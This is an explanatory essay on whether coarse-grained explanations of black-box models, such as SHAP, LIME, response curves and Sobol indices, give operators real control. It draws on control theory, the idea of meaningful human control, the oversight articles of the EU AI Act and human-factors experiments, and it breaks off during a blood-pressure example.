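# Can coarse-grained explanations of black-box systems give operators meaningful control over their behaviour?

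## What coarse explanations contain and what operator control means

Explainable AI is a field of machine-learning research that tries to show people why a model produces the outputs it does. A modern classifier may combine millions of numbers to reach one answer, far more than anyone can follow, so most of the field's methods summarise its behaviour, for example by ranking the inputs by importance or plotting how the output changes as one input rises. The people who receive these summaries are often in charge of the system, and their employers expect them to notice when it goes wrong and do something about it. It is an open question how much the summaries help operators do this, and how much they only make operators more comfortable with the system.

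A radiologist reads chest X-rays with the help of a neural network, which takes in an image and returns a probability of pneumonia, such as 0.87 for the current patient. The network is a black-box system, meaning that the operator can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot usefully read its inner workings. Even if the vendor handed over the network's internal weights, the radiologist would learn nothing from them. An operator is anyone who runs, supervises or corrects a system in use. The patient is not an operator, because they are affected by the output but have no part in running the network.

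In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition, reserving "black-box" for systems whose learned logic even experts cannot understand. They contrast such systems with a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to score families' risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool is a logistic regression, which bases each score on a weighted sum of variables, so an auditor can look up the weights and see which variables raise a score, which nobody can do with an image network. For black-box systems, they argue, approximate explanation after the fact is technically necessary, and auditors have to work indirectly by testing how the system behaves.

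The radiologist's software shows a heat map beside the score of 0.87, colouring the regions of the image that raised the score. The manual has a chart of how the average score rises with the patient's age. Both are coarse-grained explanations because each merges many details of the network's behaviour into a few quantities.

### Which inputs matter

The heat map is a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed to an output. Most of the attributions operators see come from four methods. In the formulas below, f is the system, x is a case with n inputs, x_j is one of those inputs, and E is an average over cases.

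Permutation importance compares the system's error before and after someone scrambles one input:

I_j = E[ L(y, f(x with x_j shuffled)) ] − E[ L(y, f(x)) ]

Here y is the right answer and L measures the error. The formula measures how much the system's error increases when we give each patient another patient's value of input j and leave the other inputs unchanged.

The gradient is the slope of the output at one case:

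g_j(x) = ∂f / ∂x_j

The partial derivative with respect to input j is the rate at which the output changes when input j changes slightly and all other inputs stay fixed. For an image, there is one such number per pixel, and plotting them gives a simple heat map.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple formula around one case. It picks the weights w that minimise

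Σ_z π_x(z) · ( f(z) − w_0 − Σ_j w_j z_j )²

The software makes many altered copies z of the case and runs the system on them. It then finds the weighted sum that best matches the system's outputs, with the copies nearest the original counting most (π_x is the nearness weight). The full method also penalises sums with many terms.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players:

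φ_j(x) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S keep this patient's values and the others vary. Input j's score is the average change in expected output when j is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the patient's inputs one at a time. The scores add up to the difference between this patient's output and the average output.

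### How the output varies

The chart in the manual is a response curve, a plot or table of how the output changes as one input varies, usually averaged over the others. Its standard form is the partial dependence curve:

PD_j(t) = E[ f(t, x_−j) ]

where x_−j means all inputs except j. Set input j to the value t for every patient, leave their other inputs as they are, average the outputs, and repeat for each t.

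Sobol indices reduce the variation to shares. Each input gets two:

S_j = Var( E[f | x_j] ) / Var(f)  and  T_j = E[ Var(f | x_−j) ] / Var(f)

The first-order index S_j is the share of the output's variance that input j accounts for by itself. The total index T_j is the share that remains once every other input is known, so it also includes j's interactions with the other inputs.

Gradients, LIME and SHAP give local explanations, which concern one case. Permutation importance, partial dependence and Sobol indices give global ones, which describe the system over a population of cases. Analysts often average the size of SHAP scores over many cases to get a global ranking. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare all such summaries to approximate scientific models. Newton's mechanics fails at very large and very small scales, but an engineer who knows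 this can rely on it elsewhere. Similarly, anyone who simplifies a classifier has to trade off the summary's simplicity, the range of cases it covers and its accuracy within that range, and the person who receives the summary has to know its range. Few do, because researchers seldom test or document it. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that local approximations can then give "false assurances", because they describe only the part of the model around one decision and are no evidence that the rest is sound.

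Accuracy within the range is called faithfulness, which means that the explanation agrees with what the system does. Faithfulness is necessary but not sufficient. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to be useful. Two very small models illustrate this.

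### Two models with two inputs

Let a and b be independent inputs, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first model is f = 2a + b. The second is f = a × b, which gives +1 when the inputs match and −1 when they differ. Suppose both models are always right, so any error comes from the shuffling. Error is the squared difference between the model's output and the correct value.

| Summary | f = 2a + b | f = a × b |
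|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 8 for a, 2 for b | 2 for each |
| Gradient | 2 for a, 1 for b, in every case | b for input a, a for input b |
| SHAP | 2a for input a, b for input b | +0.5 for each if the inputs agree, −0.5 for each if they differ |
| Partial dependence | a line from −2 to +2 for a, from −1 to +1 for b | flat at 0 for each |
| First-order Sobol index | 0.8 for a, 0.2 for b | 0 for each |
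| Total Sobol index | 0.8 for a, 0.2 for b | 1 for each |

An operator can rebuild the sum entirely from the summaries. The first-order indices add up to 1, so the inputs don't interact and the two curves give the exact effect of each. An operator who wants a higher output knows to raise input a first and knows how much difference that will make. LIME recovers the same weights, 2 and 1.

The results are different for the product of a and b. Shuffling a changes its value half the time, and each change flips the output, so the average squared error is 2, the same as guessing by coin toss. So the output depends heavily on both inputs. Yet whether a is fixed at +1 or −1, the output is +1 or −1 equally often, depending on b, so the average curve is flat. SHAP divides the credit evenly. When a = b = +1, revealing the first input leaves the expected output at 0 and revealing the second raises it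 to 1. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.5.

Every number in the right-hand column is correct, but together they do not show an operator who can set a how to get an output of +1. The right rule is "make a match b". The importance score shows that a matters, and the curve shows that changing a has no effect on average, but neither shows which way to set it. The gap between a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1 is more helpful, since it shows that the inputs work only in combination and that the flat curves do not mean the inputs have no effect. However, the operator still does not know how to set a.

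The local scores come closer. The gradient for a equals b, so its sign gives the right direction in any single case, but that direction reverses when b changes sign. SHAP scores are easier to misread. In the sum, flipping an input changes the output by minus twice its score. An operator who applies that rule to the product when both inputs are +1 will expect flipping a to lower the output by 1 and flipping both inputs to lower it by 2. In fact, flipping a lowers it by 2, and flipping both leaves it unchanged. LIME's weights depend on how much less it counts copies of the case with more flipped inputs, a setting the operator may never see. If a copy with one flip counts half as much as the original and a copy with two flips counts a quarter as much, each input in this case gets a weight of 1/3. If all copies count equally, each gets 0, and if the count drops very steeply with each flip, each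 approaches 1.

Mittelstadt and colleagues make the same point with an example from the computer scientist Tim Miller. Someone takes a creature with six legs and four wings for a bee, and would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. With a single weight per input, there is no good way to show whether the belief depends wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings, or weakly on both, because the two features count jointly. How much inputs interact like this in a real system has to be measured. Many useful systems may be closer to a sum of their inputs than to a product, but a theorem on attributions shows that the problem is not limited to toy examples.

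### Control, reassurance and the operator's three levers

Control here means the ability to bring about a chosen change in a system's behaviour reliably, without unwanted changes elsewhere. Suppose the radiologist finds that the network raises too many false alarms on images from portable scanners. Removing one false alarm by luck would not count as control, and neither would removing all of them with a change that also makes the network miss real pneumonia in the same wards.

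Reassurance is a rise in confidence, trust or felt understanding without a matching rise in control. For example, a heat map highlights the lung, and the radiologist thinks the network is using the right part of the image and more readily accepts its output of 0.87. If the heat map makes wrong outputs easier to accept to the same degree, the hospital has gained nothing. For the hospital to benefit, the heat map would have to improve discrimination, which is an operator's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

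People who build explanations often want both to increase trust and to help with debugging, and they do not always check which they achieved. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most common type, and 70.6% had used one of its 16 versions. Enhancing trust was a goal for 58.8%, and debugging for 52.9%. While 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, 23.5% had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it. Most still found the methods at least moderately helpful. The sample is small, and Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to respond. Still, a team that aims for trust and does not check its explanations can reach that goal through reassurance alone.

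Whether an explanation gives control depends on the operator's levers, meaning the things they can change: a single decision, the inputs, the conditions of use, or the system itself. The three most important uses of these levers require different information.

The radiologist can override an output by reporting no pneumonia despite the 0.87. To support this, the explanation only has to help the radiologist judge whether that particular output is wrong. The radiologist doesn't need a theory of the whole network or a way to repair it.

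A hospital can also look for a fault that affects many outputs and restrict the network's use to avoid it. For example, the network might rely on a watermark that one clinic's scanner prints in the corner of its images, because that clinic treats sicker patients. The watermark would be a spurious feature, meaning an input the system relies on even though it has no proper bearing on the task. Once staff know about it, they can keep that clinic's images away from the network or crop out the corner first. To reveal such a fault, the explanation must point to a pattern across cases, including cases where the output happened to be right.

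Changing the system itself requires the most knowledge. Someone who retrains the network, edits its inputs or alters its internal weights so that it stops using the watermark but still detects pneumonia needs to know what a given change will do across all inputs. An average curve can't show this for a system like a × b. Radiologists can seldom make such changes themselves, so a hospital may have to persuade the vendor's engineers to make them.

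### Meaningful human control

According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems, and within a year it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The phrase still has no agreed definition. The most developed philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which adapts a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper turns these two requirements into two conditions on a technical system together with the people around it.

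The tracking condition requires a system to be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if the relevant facts or reasons were different. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that correctly distinguishes photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but does so by detecting snow in the background. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf. Its past accuracy hides the fact that it tracks the wrong property. To track the right one, it would have to keep giving the right answer across a wide range of situations that have not occurred, with both snow and green fields in the background.

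Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for what it does. The interview study *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road* applies both conditions to physicians who work with decision-support software, where that person could be the doctor using the software or someone involved in its design.

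Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether that person needs to know only how a system typically behaves or needs expert knowledge of its inner logic, and observes that the framework leaves this vague on purpose so that designers can adapt it to different settings. If knowing typical behaviour is enough, a response curve and an importance ranking may largely meet the tracing condition. If it is not, they may leave a doctor formally responsible for a network whose mistakes the doctor cannot foresee. Kozlovski adds that being named as the responsible person is not enough to meet the condition, which also requires suitable training and a technically feasible way to act.

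Meaningful human control in this sense overlaps with operator control, but a system can have either without the other. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts the framework with classical control engineering, which studies the causal link between a controller and a machine. Tracking concerns whether the machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require these to be the operator's reasons, and a system can pass if it sufficiently tracks those of designers, legislators or others in the chain of design and use. A radiologist could therefore have no real control over a network that satisfies the tracking condition. Conversely, a person may be able to switch a system on and off at will while it identifies wolves by the snow in the background. A heat map that reveals this reliance on snow is evidence about tracking,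 and it gives someone control once they can act on it.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

European law requires part of this. The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, which it defines partly by a list of uses and partly by reference to existing product-safety law. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect it, and foreseeable risks. They must also describe any capability to provide information relevant to explaining the output, but only "where applicable". That wording does not seem to oblige a vendor to add an explanation feature to a system that lacks one.

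Article 14 concerns the people who watch the system at work. The provider must supply it in such a way that they are able, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
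- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Companies and institutions, more than the overseer, are responsible for making this possible. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

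These provisions cover two of the three levers fairly well. An overseer must be able to override the system's output, and monitoring for anomalies, backed by the power to suspend the system, amounts to finding faults and restricting use. The overseer has no comparable power to change the system, so the hospital must rely on its report to the provider. Article 14 also requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, but it does not set a measure of effectiveness. A hospital might display heat maps and train its staff about automation bias without ever finding out whether the staff catch more of the network's errors.

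As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them without changing the wording of Articles 13 and 14. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. A diagnostic network regulated as a medical device would probably come under the later date. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit specific requirements for such products, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where product law already protects people equally well. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant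 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

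## When a rough model is enough to steer a system

Engineers controlled systems they did not fully understand long before anyone trained a neural network. Operators of 1940s chemical works, for example, kept temperatures and pressures close to their targets even though nobody had written down how all the pipes, valves and tanks behaved together. They relied on feedback, which means measuring a system's output and using the result to adjust its input. Feedback is the best theoretical argument for coarse explanations because it lets operators correct many errors without knowing what caused them.

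### Two numbers from an opaque plant

Control engineers call the system they want to control the plant. The usual device for controlling one is a PID controller, which sets the plant's input u from the error e, the gap between the target and the measured output:

u = k_p · ( e + (1/T_i) ∫ e dt + T_d · de/dt )

The three terms respond to the present error, the error accumulated so far and the speed at which the error is changing. Someone has to choose k_p, T_i and T_d. In 1942 John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published a way to do this without a model of the plant, which Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, describe. The engineer raises the input by one unit, records the output and draws a straight line along the steepest part of the recorded curve. The line crosses the time axis at τ, which is roughly the plant's delay, and the vertical axis at a distance a below zero. The settings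 follow from these two numbers:

| Controller | k_p | T_i | T_d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present error only | 1/a | – | – |
| Present and accumulated error | 0.9/a | 3τ | – |
| All three terms | 1.2/a | 2τ | 0.5τ |

If a is 0.5 and τ is 2 minutes, the full controller gets k_p = 2.4, T_i = 4 minutes and T_d = 1 minute. The engineer needs no other facts about the plant, however many parts it has. The recorded curve resembles the response curve in the radiologist's manual, except that the controller keeps measuring the output after setup.

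Ziegler and Nichols found the rule by tuning controllers by hand for a range of simulated plants and looking for a pattern, so it works best on similar plants. Åström and Murray think it uses too little information and leaves the controlled system too close to instability. They test a variant of the rule on a simplified model of an atomic force microscope. In this variant, the engineer turns up k_p until the plant oscillates, then notes the gain and the period. The resulting stability margin is 0.31, where 0 means the system is on the brink of instability. An improved rule also uses how far the output eventually moves per unit of input, which raises the margin to 0.61.

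### Plants that look alike until someone steers them

Two textbook plants show how much feedback can hide. In the first, the output y settles down by itself, and in the second it runs away:

dy/dt = −y + 100u  (settling plant)
dy/dt = +y + 100u  (runaway plant)

Engineers write the two plants as 100/(s + 1) and 100/(s − 1), where s stands for differentiation with respect to time. If an operator holds the input at 1, the settling plant's output levels off at 100, while the runaway plant's output passes 600 within two seconds and keeps growing. Anyone comparing these responses would expect the plants to need very different handling.

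Now suppose the operator applies unit feedback, setting the input to u = r − y, where r is the target. Substituting this into the equations gives:

dy/dt = −101y + 100r, or 100/(s + 101)
dy/dt = −99y + 100r, or 100/(s + 99)

With a target of 1, the settling plant ends at 0.990 and the runaway plant at 1.010, and both get there within about a twentieth of a second. The feedback contributes −100y, which far outweighs the difference between −y and +y, so an operator could control this plant without knowing whether it was stable or unstable.

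Plants that respond almost identically without feedback can also behave very differently with it. Åström and Murray compare the settling plant with 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²), which adds two lags of 0.025 seconds each. On a chart where the output takes about five seconds to level off, the two curves are almost indistinguishable. Under unit feedback, however, the plant with the extra lags oscillates with ever larger swings. Feedback makes the settling plant respond about a hundred times faster, and at that speed a correction that arrives a twentieth of a second late pushes the output the wrong way.

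The instability can be checked by hand. With feedback, the lagging plant's behaviour depends on the roots of

0.000625s³ + 0.050625s² + 1.05s + 101 = 0

A cubic with positive coefficients describes a stable system only if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the two outer ones. Here the products are 0.053 and 0.063, so the system is unstable. If the operator halved the feedback strength, the last coefficient would fall to 51 and the outer product to 0.032, and the plant would be stable again.

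The engineer Glenn Vinnicombe devised a measure of distance between plants, from 0 to 1, that reflects how differently they behave under feedback. The distance is 0.02 between the settling and runaway plants and 0.98 between the settling and lagging plants, and Vinnicombe recommended staying below 1/3. The JuliaControl software guide *When are two systems similar?* concludes from the same plants that the right measure of similarity may depend on what the model is for. The detail an operator needs likewise depends on the goal and the feedback available, so a summary can be good enough even if it omits whether the plant runs away, but useless if it omits a lag of a fortieth of a second.

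Researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful by comparing its outputs with the system's outputs one case at a time, which is like comparing plants without feedback. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, point out that a simple imitation of an opaque controller may match its outputs well and still produce different behaviour once it is connected to the plant. Their method fits if-then rules to the controller, runs the plant once under the controller and once under the rules, and adjusts the rules to narrow the gap between the two runs.

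### How wrong the model can be

Suppose a hospital wants its pneumonia network to flag 5% of images, but it flags 12%. Staff can raise the score above which the network flags an image. From a response curve, they estimate that each small step of the threshold lowers the flag rate by m̂ percentage points. Every week they measure the error, e, and move the threshold by e/m̂ steps. If a step really lowers the rate by m points, the next week's error is

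e_next = (1 − m/m̂) · e

The error shrinks with each correction as long as the curve gets the direction of the effect right and the true effect is less than twice the estimate (0 < m/m̂ < 2). If the true effect is 1.5 times the estimate, an error of 7 points becomes −3.5, then 1.75, then about −0.9. This assumes a fairly straight curve and a steady mix of patients, but the staff don't need to know what the network looks at in an image.

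They have only controlled the flag rate, though. The network may now miss more real pneumonia, and the weekly count of flags would not show it. To find out, the hospital would have to compare the unflagged images with confirmed diagnoses, which may arrive months later or never. Feedback makes up for missing detail only in the quantities that someone measures. It also requires that the same adjustment always move the output in the same direction. In the product model f = a × b, the effect of a on f reverses when b changes sign, so a correction that worked before the change makes the error worse after it.

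Åström and Murray give a general version of this tolerance. Let T be the controlled system's response from target to output, and δ the model's relative error at a given frequency. The system stays stable if |δ| < 1/|T| at every frequency, provided the error does not introduce an instability. For a cruise control designed for a 1,600 kg car in fourth gear at 25 metres per second, the model can be wrong by 87% at the most sensitive frequency, and by a factor of about five at a much higher one, and the system will still be stable. They also simulated the same controller on a 3° hill with masses up to 2,000 kg, three different gears and speeds from 10 to 40 metres per second, and the largest speed error stayed between 0.2 and 0.6 metres per second.

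In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) wants AI researchers to adopt such methods. In his toy example, a language model's score for some behaviour, such as toxicity, is a weighted sum of its internal parameters plus noise, and a controller adjusts the parameters to hold the score at a target. He assumes the weights are known. For a real language model, most of the work would be finding weights that stay valid after each adjustment.

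### How much an operator has to observe

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, looked for the least that any controller must have. His answer was the law of requisite variety, which *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Each V is the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes (E), disturbances (D) or controller responses (R). K is the variation that the system absorbs passively. With eight possible disturbances (3 bits), two responses (1 bit) and no passive absorption, at least four different outcomes (2 bits) remain. An operator with only two responses cannot reduce this minimum, even with an explanation that distinguishes all eight disturbances. More responses would help, as would a response that gives the same result whatever the disturbance. An off switch does this, but it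 also stops everything useful the system does.

In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby connected the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, later proved a bound on what measurement can add:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

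H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Touchette and Lloyd show in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2001) that each bit of measurement lets a controller remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could have removed without measuring. Uncertainty here is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands heads. The limit is ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C). ΔH_closed is the fall in the system's entropy when the controller can use measurements, and ΔH_open is the largest fall it can achieve without them, over all possible starting distributions. I(X; C) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the controller's action C reveals about the system's initial state X.

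Their simplest example is a system with one bit that the controller can only keep or flip. The product model works the same way, since b has 1 bit of entropy and the operator keeps or flips it by setting a. An operator who cannot see b cannot make the output more predictable, so ΔH_open is 0. To be sure of the output, the operator must observe exactly one bit, the value of b. If they misread b one time in ten, they get only 0.53 bits of information about it, and the output is wrong one time in ten.

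A global explanation, such as an importance ranking or an average curve, is the same for every case, so it carries no information about the value of b in a particular case. A local explanation can carry that information, as the gradient for a does. Often, though, b is an input the operator can already read, and they lack the rule for using it. A global explanation could supply that rule if it could express "make a match b".

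The bound is only a minimum. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates this with a game in which a computer picks a random five-bit string and the player enters one too. If the strings match, the computer outputs five zeros. Otherwise it outputs its own string. A player who sees none of the computer's string can reduce the output's entropy to 4.94 bits at best. A player who sees the first two bits can reduce it to 4.63, so two bits of information remove only 0.31 more bits of uncertainty. A player who sees all five can remove all the uncertainty, or can waste the information by always entering the computer's string with every bit flipped.

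An operator can also lower the output's entropy without getting the desired result. In the product model, an operator who always sets a to the opposite of b gets −1 every time, even if the goal was +1. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to reduce entropy as only a prerequisite for control. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) cites a 2013 proposal by Delvenne and Sandberg for extending the bound to more general costs.

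A controller can make full use of the information in a coarse measurement. In another of Touchette and Lloyd's examples, the state is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval, and the sensor reports only which of several equal cells it is in. The controller then shifts the state by the distance from that cell's midpoint to the target. If the interval is 16 units wide and each cell is 2 units wide, the sensor supplies 3 bits and the controller removes exactly 3 bits of uncertainty. The state ends up within 1 unit of the target, so the only effect of the coarse measurement is less precise control. But in a chaotic system, small differences grow at every step, and the controller loses control altogether unless it gathers information at least as fast as the system creates uncertainty.

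### Does a good controller need a model?

A famous theorem in cybernetics appears to conflict with the idea that two numbers can be enough to run a chemical plant. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two match part for part. If that were right, a coarse explanation could never be enough.

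The mathematics behind the theorem supports a more modest claim. A regulator observes the system's state S and picks a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The best regulators make the entropy of Z as low as possible. If a regulator chose at random between responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. The best regulators therefore never choose at random between such responses. They may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this adds needless complexity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always gives the same response in the same state, which can be written as R = h(S).

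The theorem's "model" is just that function h. Surf Wiki's *Good regulator theorem* notes that the mapping is a homomorphism, which may merge many states into one, rather than an isomorphism. The rule "heat on below 20 degrees, off above" would qualify. If one response is best in every state, h is constant and the "model" contains no information about the system.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the theorem's notion of a model is too weak. In his version, the regulator has incomplete knowledge of the system and tries to score well on some measure of value, not just keep entropy low. It also has to compress its observations into a summary before it learns which of many goals it must pursue. If the goals are varied enough, the summary must keep everything the observations imply about the state of the system. The regulator needs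 a real model because its goals vary, and with one fixed goal it could throw most of the information away.

Two more recent results support the same conclusion. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, and that the model is exact if the agent is optimal. Richens and colleagues proved a similar result in *General agents contain world models* (2025) for agents that can pursue many multi-step goals in an environment they fully observe.

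The 2025 proof includes a method for recovering the agent's model from its choices. To estimate how likely the agent takes an action to be to open a door, someone can let it choose between two goals, either that the door opens at most k times in n attempts or that it opens more than k times. A competent agent picks the goal that is more likely to succeed. The value of k at which the agent switches goals shows roughly how often it acts as if the door will open. The estimate is more accurate for longer goals and more competent agents. Agents that pursue only one-step goals do not need a model, and the method recovers no useful one from them.

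An operator with one goal and good feedback is much closer to that last kind of agent. The hospital staff who adjusted the flag threshold needed only one slope, and their estimate of it could be off by half. Someone who has to handle new scanners, new kinds of patient and unforeseen goals needs to predict what the network will do in situations they have not seen. The proofs apply only to agents that perform well over a wider range of goals or changes than most jobs demand, and the model could be in the operator's head rather than in the explanation. But a ranking of inputs is not such a model, and an operator who has nothing else should not expect to cope with much novelty.

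### When merging details does no harm

Any summary merges things, and some merging is free. To know whether a product of two whole numbers is even, it is enough to know whether each number is odd or even. Their exact values make no difference. For an operator, merging many detailed inputs x into one quantity m(x) is harmless if every detailed way of producing the same value of m has the same effect on the outcome Y. In the notation of causal inference, where do(x) means that someone sets the inputs to x:

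E[Y | do(x)] = E[Y | do(x′)] whenever m(x) = m(x′)

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines describe a case where a rough model is not enough to steer a system. Doctors used to measure total cholesterol, which is mainly the sum of LDL and HDL. In their example, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it, so an instruction to lower total cholesterol is ambiguous. Suppose for simplicity that risk rises with LDL minus HDL. A patient with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50 then has a risk score of 80. Lowering LDL to 110 and lowering HDL to 30 both reduce total cholesterol by 20, but the first lowers the risk score to 60 and the second raises it to 100.

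Drugs that raise HDL have since mostly failed to prevent heart attacks, so HDL may not protect anyone. Even if it doesn't, the instruction to lower total cholesterol would be ambiguous, because lowering LDL would help and lowering HDL would do nothing. More data on total cholesterol would not resolve the ambiguity. A study would measure the average effect of the mix of diets and drugs its patients used, and a different mix could give a different result.

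A coarse explanation of a black-box system can group together changes that affect the system differently. For example, a chart might show that a network's pneumonia score rises with the brightness of the lower lung. Both fluid and the scanner's exposure setting can make that region brighter. A technician could reduce the brightness by correcting the exposure or editing the image, but the network may respond differently to each.

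A summary's safety depends on whether it groups together cases that respond alike, and the number of details it contains is a poor guide to this. In the product model, knowing whether a and b match helps an operator more than all the importance scores and average curves. Most explanation methods group by input, whether or not the inputs act separately.

### What people need to know to operate a device

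The theorems describe ideal controllers, and people may need more help or different help. David Kieras and Susan Bovair tested this in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1984). Participants learned to operate a panel of switches, buttons and lights. Both groups had the same training in the procedures, but one learned them by rote, while the other first learned a device model in which the panel belonged to a spaceship's weapon and energy flowed from the ship's power through a series of components to the weapon.

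The group with the device model learned the procedures 28% faster than the rote group. They got 80% right in retention tests, against 67% for the rote group, and carried out the procedures 17% faster. The largest difference was in finding shortcuts. When procedures contained unnecessary steps, the model group found the shorter version 40% of the time, compared with 8% for the rote group. In a second experiment, participants had to work out the procedures themselves, and those with the device model did this much more easily.

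A third experiment varied the content of the device model. Knowing which control connected to which component helped participants, because they could deduce the steps from that. The spaceship story, descriptions of the components and general principles about how they worked made no difference. The useful information was quite coarse, since participants did not need to know what happened inside a component, but a list of the most important switches would not have included it.

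Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent found that people can also learn to control a system without being able to explain it. In *On the Relationship Between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984), participants ran a simulated sugar factory and tried to keep its output at 9,000 tons by choosing the size of the workforce each turn. With output P in thousands of tons and workforce W in hundreds, the factory followed a rule that participants never saw:

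P_new = 2W − P_old + a random −1, 0 or +1

An average response curve would correctly show that more workers produce more sugar, but it would not be enough to run the factory, because the manager also has to take the last output into account. If output starts at 6,000 tons and the manager keeps 900 workers, output jumps to 12,000, falls back to 6,000 and keeps alternating, apart from random variation. After 7,000 tons, for example, the right workforce is 800.

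With practice, participants got better at hitting the target but no better at answering questions about how the factory worked. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control, unless they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them. Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey (1995) later found evidence that people in this task largely remember particular situations and what worked in them, which would explain why they had no rule to report. The effect of instruction is the more worrying finding for anyone evaluating explanations, because an operator can give better answers about a system after reading an explanation and still be no better at running it.

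People can even operate a system with a false theory of how it works. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), the anthropologist Willett Kempton used interviews, including twelve with Michigan residents, to study how people think a thermostat works. Some correctly described a switch that turns the furnace on below the chosen temperature and off above it. Others thought it was a valve, like the control on a gas burner or a car's accelerator, and that a higher setting makes the furnace burn harder. Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans held the valve theory.

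The valve theory is wrong about most home furnaces of the time, which ran at one rate or not at all. Someone who believes it will turn the dial to 30 degrees to warm a cold house faster, gain nothing, and have to turn it down again when the house overheats. But the theory also leads people to conclude, correctly, that turning the dial down at night saves fuel. Some people with the switch theory doubted this because they thought reheating the house in the morning would use up the savings. They understood how the thermostat worked but left out the heat that a warm house loses overnight. Households with either theory stayed reasonably warm because the thermostat measured the temperature and corrected it.

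## What importance scores and response curves leave out

An operator without the constant feedback a thermostat gets has to know in advance how changing an input will change the output. Importance scores seem to provide this information. If a model estimates a patient's risk of a stroke at 0.60, and the patient's blood pressure of 150 has a score of +0.20, a doctor would probably conclude that a slightly lower pressure would lower the estimate.

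The score does not settle that. To keep the arithmetic simple, let blood pressure be the only input, and let the software compare every patient with a reference patient whose pressure is 120 and whose estimated risk is 0.40. SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the two outputs, so a single input always gets 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20. Both of these models fit:

| Blood pressure | Model A | Model B |
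|---|---|---|
| 120 (reference patient) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 140 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 145 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 150 (this patient) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

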